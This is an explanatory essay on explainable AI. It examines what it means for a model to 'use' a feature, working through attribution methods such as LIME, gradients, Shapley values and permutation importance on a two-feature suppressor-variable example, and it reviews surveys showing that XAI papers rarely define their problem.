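# What it means for a model to "use" a feature: defining the problems that explainable AI is meant to solve

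## Models, attribution scores and a two-feature example

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of machine learning research that aims to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes XAI as an umbrella term for algorithms that offer insight into a model, its training data, a given input, or the interplay between these. The results usually reach people as statements in ordinary language, such as that the model "used" a patient's age or "based its decision" on a patch of tissue in a scan. These statements sound factual, and the people who receive them are supposed to act on them, but it is much less clear what would make one true.

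*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), gives a standard example. A model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME picks out the symptoms in the patient's record that "led to the prediction". Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. According to the paper, a doctor who sees this can make an informed decision about whether to trust the model.

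The statement that sneezing led to the prediction may mean that the model would have given a lower probability of flu if the record had not listed sneezing. This is a claim about the model, and anyone with access to the model can check it by editing the record. The statement may also mean that sneezing goes with flu among real patients and that the model learned this from its training data. A doctor would probably hear both claims at once, and Ribeiro and colleagues do not say which one they mean. The ambiguity does no harm in this example, because both claims are presumably true.

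People are loose in the same way when they describe models in terms of attention or reasons. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a teaching text, defines an important pixel as one where a small change would most change the prediction, then describes it as a pixel the network is "looking at". That description suggests much more than the exact definition does, for instance that the network found something there.

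### Features, targets and attributions

Most of these models come from supervised learning, in which a computer learns a function from examples. Each example in the training data pairs an input with the correct answer. Training adjusts numbers inside the function, called parameters, until its answers come close to the correct ones. The aim is to do well on new inputs whose answers aren't yet known.

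Haufe and colleagues use the example of a neural network that predicts outcomes for patients in critical care. A *feature* is one of the model's input variables, such as the patient's age or whether the patient had a particular condition before admission. In an image classifier, the features are usually the pixels. The *target* is the real-world quantity that the model should predict, here whether the patient dies. The *output* is the number that the model computes. A good model's output is close to the target, but a feature can be related to one in a way that it isn't related to the other. Once training is over and the parameters are fixed, the output depends only on the features. The target and the training data shaped the parameters but are no longer part of the calculation.

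An *attribution method* gives each feature an importance score. A global method gives one score per feature for the whole model, so age has the same importance for all patients. A local method, as in the flu example, gives scores for a single prediction, so age may matter a lot for one patient and hardly at all for another.

### How the methods arrive at a score

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear model, in which the score for a class such as "dog" is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. In that case, they wrote, it is "easy to see" that the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance. A deep network is far from linear, so they approximated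 it near the given image with a linear function (its first-order Taylor expansion), whose weights are the gradient. A single back-propagation pass computes all of these weights. For a colour image, they took the largest magnitude among each pixel's colour channels and displayed the results as a picture, called a saliency map.

Simonyan and colleagues interpreted this map as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the class score the most, which is what a gradient measures. They also expected those pixels to lie on the object, a claim about the photograph that does not follow from the definition. They tested it by turning the maps into bounding boxes for an object localisation contest. The boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, although the network had been trained only on image labels, without any bounding boxes. So in many photographs, the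 marked pixels are roughly where the object is.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it. It works in four steps:

1. It rewrites the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, each either present or absent. For a text these are words. For an image they are patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many altered copies of the input by removing random selections of parts (a removed patch turns grey) and runs the model on every copy.
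3. It gives each copy a weight according to its distance D from the original, using the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Copies that resemble the original count for more.
4. It fits a linear model with a limited number of parts to the outputs, taking the weights into account. The coefficients of this small model are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues require the small model to behave like the original only near the input. In one demonstration, they applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern that was an accident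 of this collection of posts. It is hard to think of a sense of "use" in which the classifier did not use "Posting", since the word affected the output and was correlated with the atheism class in the data.

Permutation importance is a global method that Leo Breiman introduced for random forests, which are models made of many decision trees. It measures a model's loss, meaning its average error by some chosen measure, on a set of cases with known correct answers. It then shuffles one feature's values among the cases, so that each patient receives another patient's age, for example, and measures the loss again. If the loss rises, the model's accuracy depended on that feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as the second loss divided by the first. A value of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss, and a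 value of 1 means no reliance. The ratio is undefined for a model that makes no errors, because the first loss is zero. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, avoid this problem by subtracting the losses instead. Unlike the gradient and LIME, both versions need the correct answers as well as the model.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In XAI the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Let N be the set of all features and p their number. For any subset S of the features, let v(S) stand for the model's prediction when only the features in S are available. The function v is the *value function*. The score of feature i is then

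φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds when the features in S are already there. The first is a probability: if the features arrive one by one in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i. So the Shapley value is the average amount that a feature adds, taken over all possible orders of arrival. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

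φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

with φ₂ following by exchange of the indices. The two scores add up to v({1, 2}) − v(∅), the distance between the prediction with everything available and the prediction with nothing.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized this approach under the name SHAP. They showed that LIME and several other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, and that among explanations of this form only Shapley values have three properties they considered desirable. One is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

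That result holds for a given value function but does not determine which one to use. A trained model needs a value for every input, so an absent feature must be replaced by some number, and v(S) depends on how that number is chosen. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. They discuss a model that multiplies two inputs, a and b, at the point where both equal 1. If an absent input is set to 0, the prediction is 0 unless both inputs are present, and each receives a score of ½. If an absent a is instead set to 1, while an absent b is still set to 0, then adding a changes nothing, whether it is added before or after b, and b receives the whole score of 1. The scores differ even though the model and the prediction are the same.

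### A marker and a baseline

For a word like "Posting", the question of what "use" means can stay unanswered without much harm, because influence on the output and association with the class (statistical dependence in the data) go together. The difficulty shows in a case where they separate. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave a very small one, which they built from two channels of a brain recording. One channel contains the brain signal of interest mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The other contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the signal. With numbers put in, the example is this:

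- The target y is −1 or +1, each with probability ½.
- The noise d follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and is independent of y.
- The first feature is x1 = y + d.
- The second feature is x2 = d.
- The model computes f = x1 − x2.

Substituting the features gives f = (y + d) − d = y, so the model is always right. No other linear model is, because a weighted sum of x1 and x2 plus a constant equals y for all values of y and d only if the weights are 1 and −1 and the constant is zero. A training procedure that searches for the best linear model will therefore find this one if it has enough data.

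In a medical version of the example, y is +1 for patients who have a disease and −1 for those who do not. The feature x1 is the level of some marker in the blood. People normally carry different amounts of this marker for reasons unrelated to the disease, and x2 is the patient's own baseline, measured from the population average. The marker is one unit above the baseline in patients with the disease and one unit below it in patients without. The model subtracts the baseline from the marker level, which gives y.

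Used alone, x1 can give the correct diagnosis about 84% of the time. The rule is to diagnose the disease whenever x1 is positive. For a patient who has the disease, x1 = 1 + d, which is positive when d is greater than −1, and a standard normal variable exceeds −1 with probability 0.841. By symmetry, the rule is equally accurate for patients without the disease. No other rule based on x1 alone is more accurate, because the odds in favour of the disease given x1 are e^(2·x1) to 1, which are better than even exactly when x1 is positive.

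The baseline, x2, does not predict disease on its own. It equals d, which is independent of y, so the probability of disease is ½ whatever the value of x2. Any rule based only on x2 is right 50% of the time, while a rule based on both features can be right 100% of the time.

The baseline x2 is uninformative alone, but adding it to x1 raises accuracy from 84% to 100%. For a given x1, x2 can take only two values, x1 − 1 if the patient has the disease and x1 + 1 if not, so the two features together determine the diagnosis. Across all patients, the correlation between x1 and x2 is about 0.71, because they share the noise d, and the correlation between x2 and y is zero.

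A feature like this is called a *suppressor variable*. It has no association with the target but improves prediction by removing noise from another feature. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), P. Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with the target can still improve prediction through its correlation with the other predictors. Horst chose the name because such variables suppress irrelevant variation in those predictors. Statisticians later broadened the term. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* distinguishes Horst's case, called "classical" suppression, from two other types. In one of these, reciprocal suppression, both variables correlate with the outcome. Only the classical sense applies to x2.

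Suppressors also occur outside constructed examples. Haufe and colleagues (2026) describe a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a model may need age to correct for it. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) imagine a marker whose baseline differs between the sexes, while the disease is equally common in both. A clinician who learns that sex affected the model's decision could wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease. In photographs, lighting can also be a suppressor.

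A suppressor can get as much weight as the informative feature, as in x1 − x2, or more. In a second example from the brain-recording paper, the two classes have different averages in the first channel and identical averages in the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier there puts twice as much weight on the second channel as on the first, so ranking the channels by weight would put the uninformative one first. In the paper's simulated data, the correlation with the class was 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

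A single patient can illustrate local methods. Suppose this patient has the disease and a low baseline, so y = 1 and d = −1. Then x1 = 0, x2 = −1, and the model's output is f = 0 − (−1) = 1, which is correct. The marker is exactly at the population average, so on its own it leaves the odds even, because e^0 = 1. The baseline on its own always leaves the odds even. Together they reveal the disease, because an average marker reading is high for a person whose baseline is this low.

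The patient's doctor might ask whether the model used the baseline, x2, to reach its diagnosis. Changing the baseline while leaving the marker alone changes the output by the same amount in the opposite direction. Without the baseline, the best rule based on the marker alone misdiagnoses about one patient in six. But the baseline has no association with the disease, and some researchers hold that an attribution method should never mark such a feature as important. Because f equals y, the output has no association with the baseline either, and patients with high and low baselines receive a positive diagnosis equally often.

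## How often explanation research leaves its problem undefined

Whether the model x1 − x2 uses the baseline depends on what "use" means, and most papers on explainable AI do not define it. The best available count comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They searched the abstracts of papers from three of the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable". (They give the period as 2023–2024, though their detailed results list ICLR under 2024 and 2025.) They then used a language model to pick out the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining models, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the claims made in each paper, not about whether those claims are right.

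According to Gemini's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% contained a formal definition of what they were trying to achieve, although about 20% were mainly theoretical. Moshkovitz and colleagues looked more closely at the theory and found that it usually dealt with side issues. 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. There are several competing tests for this.

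### How far to trust the 11%

To check Gemini's answers, Moshkovitz and colleagues randomly chose 25 paper-question pairs and answered each question by hand. They agreed with Gemini on 22 of them (88%). This is weak support for a figure as low as 11%. The pool had 20 questions, so probably only one or two of the pairs concerned definitions, and the error rate on that question is unknown.

Suppose Gemini's error rate for definitions is 12%, the same as its overall error rate. If nearly all the errors were papers that Gemini wrongly credited with a definition, the true share would be about 1%. If they were all definitions that Gemini missed, it would be 23%. The 88% agreement rate is also uncertain, since 22 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as 69% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). In the worst case, that would put the share of papers with definitions at 42%. Most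 papers lack a definition under all of these assumptions, but the survey can't show whether the share that have one is closer to 5% or 20%.

The 11% also depends on the wording of the question given to Gemini, which was whether a paper claims a "formal mathematical definition for what either interpretability or explainability entails". A paper that states one narrow problem exactly, without claiming to define explainability, could get a "no". For example, work on counterfactual explanations looks for the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction, and Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves praise it for its precise objective. So the 11% may well undercount papers with a clearly stated problem, though it would also include papers whose definitions are bad.

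The figure is fairly stable between conferences, from 7% at NeurIPS 2023 to 16% at ICML 2023. The same procedure gave 0% for a computer vision conference (CVPR 2025) and under 4% for a language processing conference (ACL 2025). This stability makes it less likely that the result is specific to one venue, but it is little evidence that Gemini was accurate, since it could make the same mistakes on papers from every conference. Only 18% of the 617 papers were mainly about feature attribution, so the survey measures practice in a wider field, and nobody has done the same count for definitions of feature use alone.

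### What practitioners do without a definition

The same paper reports a survey of people who had worked with explanation methods. Of the 43 respondents, nine had used only models simple enough to read directly, so the main results cover the other 34, most of whom worked in academia. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, and its 24 users named 16 different techniques. The most common reason for choosing a method was that it was easy to implement or had good documentation. Ten people said they chose a method because rigorous research supported it.

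Fifteen of the 34 respondents (44.1%) did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Even if the sample was representative, its small size gives the 44.1% figure a sampling error of about 17 percentage points either way.

The most common check was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This check could fail for the marker and its baseline, because an expert who knows that the baseline is unrelated to the disease might reject any explanation that lists it, even though the model subtracts it from every patient's marker level. Twenty respondents wanted to understand patterns in their data and 18 wanted to debug or improve a model. Someone studying the data should not conclude that the baseline is associated with the disease,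 while someone debugging or improving the model needs to know that a wrongly recorded baseline can produce a wrong diagnosis.

### Ten years of the same complaint

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which appeared around the same time as LIME, Lipton (2016) observed that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what this meant. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton settled on the second because the motives and technical descriptions in the literature varied so much.

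A year later, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) wrote that researchers largely evaluated interpretability by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They saw some sense in this, since humans are the right judges of what humans can understand. But it leaves some questions unanswerable, such as whether a model with few features is more interpretable than one with few prototypes (typical examples to which the model compares an input). They pointed to fairness and privacy as areas where researchers had written down formal criteria and rigorous work had followed.

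Lipton, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, mainly asked what makes a model or an explanation understandable. Later critics asked what makes an explanation correct, which is closer to the problem of use. In *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements* (2021), Chen and Storchan of the bank J. P. Morgan wrote that the difficulty of judging correctness was one of the biggest obstacles to using XAI in practice. In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues complained that nobody had formally defined feature importance, and cited the flu example as an interpretation too loose to verify. Their *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods* went further, saying that nobody had formally stated a concrete problem for XAI to solve. Haufe and colleagues (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) called this the fundamental limitation of the field and proposed a six-step process for fixing it.

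The last three papers come from overlapping teams, so they are not independent evidence, but others have reached similar conclusions. Bordt, Raidl and Von Luxburg (2025) say in *Position: Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that it is often unclear what explanation algorithms are for, and that research papers scarcely discuss how the results relate to the questions people have.

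The critics have also found it hard to define the problem. In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues consider importance as influence on the model's decision. For a linear model, they equate the influential features with those that have non-zero weights. They say a direct definition is harder for more complex models, and they don't attempt one.

### Vague capabilities and the question behind them

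In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) find the same implicit reasoning in many papers: a model lacks a capability such as explainability or transparency, an XAI algorithm supplies it, and the capability then helps to achieve a goal, often trust. Since the capability has no precise definition, it is hard to check whether the algorithm supplies it or whether it leads to the goal. Renftle and colleagues also doubt that it leads to the goal. People can receive an explanation and remain unconvinced, and they can trust an unexplained system because of its past performance or the reputation of those who promote it.

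They suggest starting from users' questions instead. Their example is Alice, whose spam filter has classified an email as spam. She might ask how the filter distinguishes spam from other email. She might also ask what distinguishes spam from other email, which is a question about the world that would make sense even if the filter did not exist. *Explaining Any ML Model?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the argument, lists seven such questions and concludes that existing algorithms address only the one about how the filter distinguishes spam. In general terms, that question is how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret. The seven questions come from a thought experiment, not from interviews, so real users may well have others.

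This general question is trivial for x1 − x2 because the formula is already simple and both attributes have a plain meaning. But a doctor who understands the whole model may still not know whether to tell the patient that the baseline was a reason for the diagnosis.

### Does LIME define its own problem?

Haufe and colleagues also argue that popular XAI methods are circular. They write that many of these methods consist of an algorithm without a formal problem for it to solve, so the method itself defines the problem. Their example is LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues never say which features LIME should highlight. If "important" only means "has a high LIME score", then LIME can't be wrong about importance, and its scores carry no information beyond the fact that LIME produced them.

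This is partly unfair, because LIME does have a formal objective. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, πₓ is LIME's weighting by distance from x, L is the weighted error of g in reproducing f's outputs, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. A particular g can do well or badly by this standard, so the problem is defined independently of the algorithm.

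LIME's formula defines an approximation problem, though. Nothing in it connects a coefficient of g with the claim that a symptom "led to" a prediction. Suppose LIME varies the marker and the baseline directly and may keep both. The best g is then x1 − x2 itself, with an approximation error of zero, but this doesn't show whether the baseline, with its coefficient of −1, belongs among the reasons for the diagnosis. The objective also contains choices with no clear meaning. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention the size of the neighbourhood around x, which affects the explanation without it being explicit which aspect it should control.

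Ribeiro and colleagues ran one experiment with an independent standard of correctness. They trained sparse logistic regressions (linear classifiers in which most weights are zero) and decision trees on product reviews, limiting each classifier to at most ten features per review. They could see which features these were, so they used them as a "gold set" and measured how much of it each explanation method recovered. LIME recovered more than 90% on average.

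For simple models, Ribeiro and colleagues had a working definition of use: the model uses the features that appear in its calculation for that input. On this definition, x1 − x2 uses both features, and an explanation that omits the baseline misses half of the gold set. Haufe and colleagues would object to counting the baseline as important, since it has no association with the disease, but that disagreement is about which standard is right. The circularity charge doesn't apply to this experiment. It still applies to the random forests and neural networks for which people most need LIME, because Ribeiro and colleagues give no gold set for those models.

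### Why definitions are rare

The literature survey shows that definitions are rare, but not why. The explanations that follow are mostly conjecture, though each starts from a fact.

The lack of ground truth in real data makes explanations hard to check, but it is less convincing as the reason why definitions are missing. As Wilming and colleagues point out, real datasets do not come with the true set of important features. A photograph may have the label "dog", but it has no label for the pixels that matter, so researchers can't score an explanation the way they score a prediction. However, researchers would need a definition before they knew which labels to collect. In the two-feature example, the model, the data distribution and the purpose of each weight are all known, and people can still disagree about whether the model uses x2. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi,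 2026) also disputes that missing ground truth is to blame for the field's disagreements.

Another possible reason is that new methods are easier to publish. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask reviewers to treat the formulation of a problem as a substantive contribution, which suggests that they think reviewers undervalue it now. Haufe and colleagues describe a habit of "algorithm-first" development, in which researchers design an algorithm and then demonstrate it on datasets of their choice. The survey's finding that 77% of papers present new methods fits both accounts, but the survey covers only accepted papers. Showing that reviewers prefer methods would require comparing acceptance rates for papers on methods and papers on definitions, which neither group does.

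Axioms may also have created the impression that the definitions already existed. An axiom here is a condition that any acceptable explanation method should meet, like the three properties behind SHAP. Haufe and colleagues discuss a two-part axiom called sensitivity. If an input and a reference input differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, the method must give that feature a non-zero score. If the model's function does not depend on a feature, the method must give it a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues regard such axioms as sensible checks that do not define a correct explanation.

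The sensitivity axiom, however, implies a view of what it means for a model to use a feature. The patient with x1 = 0 and x2 = −1 gets an output of 1, while a reference patient with x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 gets an output of 0. The two differ only in the baseline, so sensitivity requires a non-zero score for it. Accepting the axiom therefore means rejecting the view that a feature must be associated with the target to count as important. Haufe and colleagues do not show that researchers stopped looking for definitions because they had axioms, though a choice like this could easily pass for a technicality.

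Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people want explanations when they cannot fully formalise what they want from a system. For example, nobody can list every way a self-driving car might fail, so people ask for explanations of its decisions instead. Lipton similarly thinks that interpretations serve aims that matter but are hard to express mathematically, such as making ethical hiring decisions. If this is right, the field attracts problems that are hard to define, whatever its researchers' habits. That would explain vagueness about goals such as safety. It seems a weaker excuse for vagueness about whether a model used a feature, because a statement about a model can be exact even when the reason for wanting it is not.

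People may not notice that "use" needs a definition, because it is an ordinary word. Linear models encourage this, because a weight seems to show how much a feature matters. Lipton warned against reading weights that way. In his example of a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immunodeficiency, presumably because people at higher risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

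Even the critics are inconsistent about what "use" means. Haufe and colleagues write that most attribution methods aim to find the features "actually used by a model", and in that passage a suppressor can be one of them. Elsewhere in the same paper, they warn that a high score for a protected attribute such as sex does not necessarily mean that the model "uses" it, since the model may only be removing its effect from other features. That is how a model uses a suppressor in the first sense, but it does not count as use in the second.

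### The case for methods first

Moshkovitz and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Methods often precede theory in machine learning. For example, researchers found deep learning architectures and algorithms before they had a theory of them, and they are still developing that theory. Trying new explanation methods gives quick feedback and may help practitioners now, while foundational work could take years. And if many current methods are broken, it may be more practical to drop them and try something else than to develop foundations for them.

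Some evidence suggests that explanation methods can help even when the problem they are meant to solve is undefined. In the practitioner survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said that XAI had helped them significantly or moderately, although people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately bad classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw some of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. LIME's explanations then helped the students without a definition of "use". After seeing them, only 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

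Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress and XAI has none. A better image classifier had higher accuracy on benchmarks that other people could run. A new explanation method has no comparable number to improve, so more methods will probably add to the confusion. They do not want researchers to stop developing methods, and they mainly criticize methods presented as useful to somebody, not research that studies the inside of models for its own sake.

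I think the reply is right about the analogy. XAI lacks both a definition of its task and a theory of why its methods work. Deep learning lacked only the theory. Its task was defined, because anyone could compare a predicted label with the correct one.

The husky experiment measured something worthwhile, whether people spot a bad classifier, so the claim that XAI has no measure of progress is a little too strong. But snow both changed that classifier's output and appeared with wolves in its training photographs, so the experiment could not distinguish one sense of "use" from another. For other tasks, Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that found no correlation between the presence of explanations and how well people and AI perform together.

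## Use as influence on the model's output

On the most common definition of use, the classifier in the husky experiment used snow simply because snow changed its output, whether or not snow also went with wolves in the data. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, equate use with causal influence on a program's output and give an exact condition for it. Write f(a, c) for the output when one feature has the value a and all the other features have the values c. The feature has *influence* if there are values a, b and c for which

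f(a, c) ≠ f(b, c)

A model uses a feature in this sense if changing that feature alone can change the output. For example, a retailer's program might choose which advertisement to show each customer. If editing only the pregnancy status in a customer's record changes the advertisement, the program uses pregnancy status. Computer security researchers call the same condition interference, and use it to describe whether one piece of information can affect what a program reveals.

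By this definition, the model x1 − x2 uses both the marker and the baseline.

Attribution researchers often assume this definition without stating it. For example, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions someone who wonders whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease, and treats this as the question of whether the watermark affects the output.

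### The case for influence

Whether a claim about influence is true depends only on f, the function computed by the model that makes the decisions. Nobody has to know how the marker relates to the disease or why people have different baselines. Anyone who can run the model can test the claim, and two inputs that differ only in the baseline but produce different outputs are enough to prove that the baseline influences the output.

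Developers need claims of this kind for debugging. Suppose a clerk enters a baseline of −1 as +1 for a patient whose marker is at 0. The output drops from 1 to −1, and the patient, who has the disease, gets a negative diagnosis. If an explanation left out the baseline because it has no association with the disease, the developer would look for the error in the wrong column.

Defining use as influence also suits people who want to change a model's decision. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what would change the bank's answer, even if the bank's model is a poor guide to who repays. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) simulated this with a logistic regression trained on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the population mean one after another, and recorded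 how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much more when the ranking used Shapley values that measure influence than when it used ones that spread credit among correlated features.

This result was close to guaranteed, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features. The first kind of Shapley value, applied to the log odds, equals how much they fall when a feature moves to its mean. The experiment confirms that the measure fits the applicant's question, but it doesn't show that applicants can act on the answer, since they can't change features such as their age.

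### Degrees of influence

The yes-or-no definition is too coarse for most purposes. As Datta and colleagues point out, it counts a feature as used if the feature matters on a single input, however improbable. A neural network usually gives every pixel some non-zero weight, so it would probably count as using every pixel of every photograph. Most attribution methods therefore measure how much influence a feature has, and they differ in the changes they consider.

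The gradient measures how the output responds to very small changes around one input. For x1 − x2 it is (1, −1) for every patient, so the two features have equal influence in opposite directions. A feature can have influence even where its gradient is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but moving x back to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

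Quantitative input influence, which Datta, Sen and Zick introduced in 2016, measures the effect of realistic changes to a feature. It is the probability that a decision changes when a randomly chosen person's value for that feature is replaced with another randomly chosen person's. Suppose a model diagnoses disease whenever x1 − x2 is positive. Replacing the marker, x1, changes the diagnosis for 50% of patients, because the new output is independent of whether the patient has the disease. Replacing the baseline, x2, changes the output to y + d − d′, where d is the patient's own baseline and d′ is the other person's. The difference d − d′ is large enough to reverse the diagnosis for about 24% of patients.

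The *interventional Shapley value* measures influence on a single prediction. It fills in the absent features with values from the population, without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here x_S is the patient's values for the features in S, X_rest is randomly drawn values for the other features, and E is the average over those draws. If the model is a weighted sum, the score of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's weight times the patient's value minus the mean.

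For the patient with x1 = 0 and x2 = −1, both features have a mean of zero, so v(∅) = 0 and v({1}) = 0 − 0 = 0. With only the baseline known, v({2}) = 0 − (−1) = 1, and with both known, v({1, 2}) = 1. Whichever order the features are added in, the marker adds 0 and the baseline adds 1. These are their scores, so the baseline gets all the credit for a correct diagnosis even though it carries no information about the disease. For a patient with the disease and an average baseline, x = (1, 0), the marker scores 1 and the baseline scores 0.

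Permutation importance is based on the model's errors. The model x1 − x2 starts with a mean squared error of 0. Shuffling the markers gives each patient another patient's y′ + d′, so the output is off by (y′ − y) + (d′ − d). Each difference in brackets has a variance of 2, so the mean squared error rises to 4. Shuffling the baselines puts the output off by only d − d′, so the mean squared error rises to 2.

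| Measure of influence | Marker, x1 | Baseline, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Chance that a replaced value changes the diagnosis | 50% | 24% |
| Interventional Shapley value at x = (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Average size of the interventional Shapley value over all patients | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared error after permutation | 4 | 2 |

Every measure gives the baseline a non-zero score, but they disagree about which feature matters more.

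### The causal argument for the interventional form

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional Shapley value, which fills in absent features using their distribution given the known ones. Because this is hard to compute, their software approximated it with the interventional form. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the interventional form is the right quantity to compute.

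This argument starts from the distinction between a property of a person and the number entered into the model. The patient's real baseline and the input x2 normally coincide, but someone can enter a different number without changing the patient. Inside the computer, the causal structure is simple because the inputs cause the output. Whether age affects blood pressure in real people doesn't matter here, because typing a new age into the model doesn't change the blood pressure field.

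Causal inference distinguishes observing a value from setting it. A doctor who observes a high marker level also learns that the patient's baseline is probably high. Someone who types a high marker level into the model learns nothing about the baseline, which keeps its ordinary distribution. The average output after setting the inputs in S is therefore E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], which is called the interventional value function.

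Janzing and colleagues illustrate the alternative with the model f(x1, x2) = x1 and two features that are always both 0 or both 1. The conditional form gives x2 a score of ¼ or −¼, although the model ignores x2, while the interventional form gives it 0. They would also defend the marker's score of 0 in the medical example, because the scores explain why an output differs from the average output and, in their view, a feature exactly at its mean contributes nothing to that difference.

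Their experiments support the interventional form less strongly than their causal argument does. They compared the two forms on linear models, took βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) as the true attribution, and found that the interventional form came closer. But the interventional form gives exactly this formula for linear models, so a supporter of the conditional form could reject it as the standard. The causal argument, which doesn't depend on the experiments, shows that the interventional form follows if the question is what happens to the output when someone changes the inputs, although answering that question can mean running the model on inputs that could not occur.

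### What the sensitivity and Dummy axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find a satisfactory experiment for evaluating attribution methods. In every test they thought of, a bad result could come from a flaw in the attribution method, a flaw in the model or the unnatural inputs that the test created. With their two-part sensitivity axiom, they tried to state requirements that any measure of influence must meet.

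The second part, also known as the Dummy axiom, is more directly about influence. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines it as requiring that a feature get a score of zero if f(a, c) = f(b, c) for all values a, b and c. A feature meets this condition exactly when it has no influence, so a method that satisfies Dummy gives non-zero scores only to features that have influence.

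Conversely, the first part requires a nonzero score for a feature that alone makes the output differ from the reference output. The gradient satisfies Dummy but fails this requirement for the function that flattens at x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output differs from the output at the reference, x = 0.

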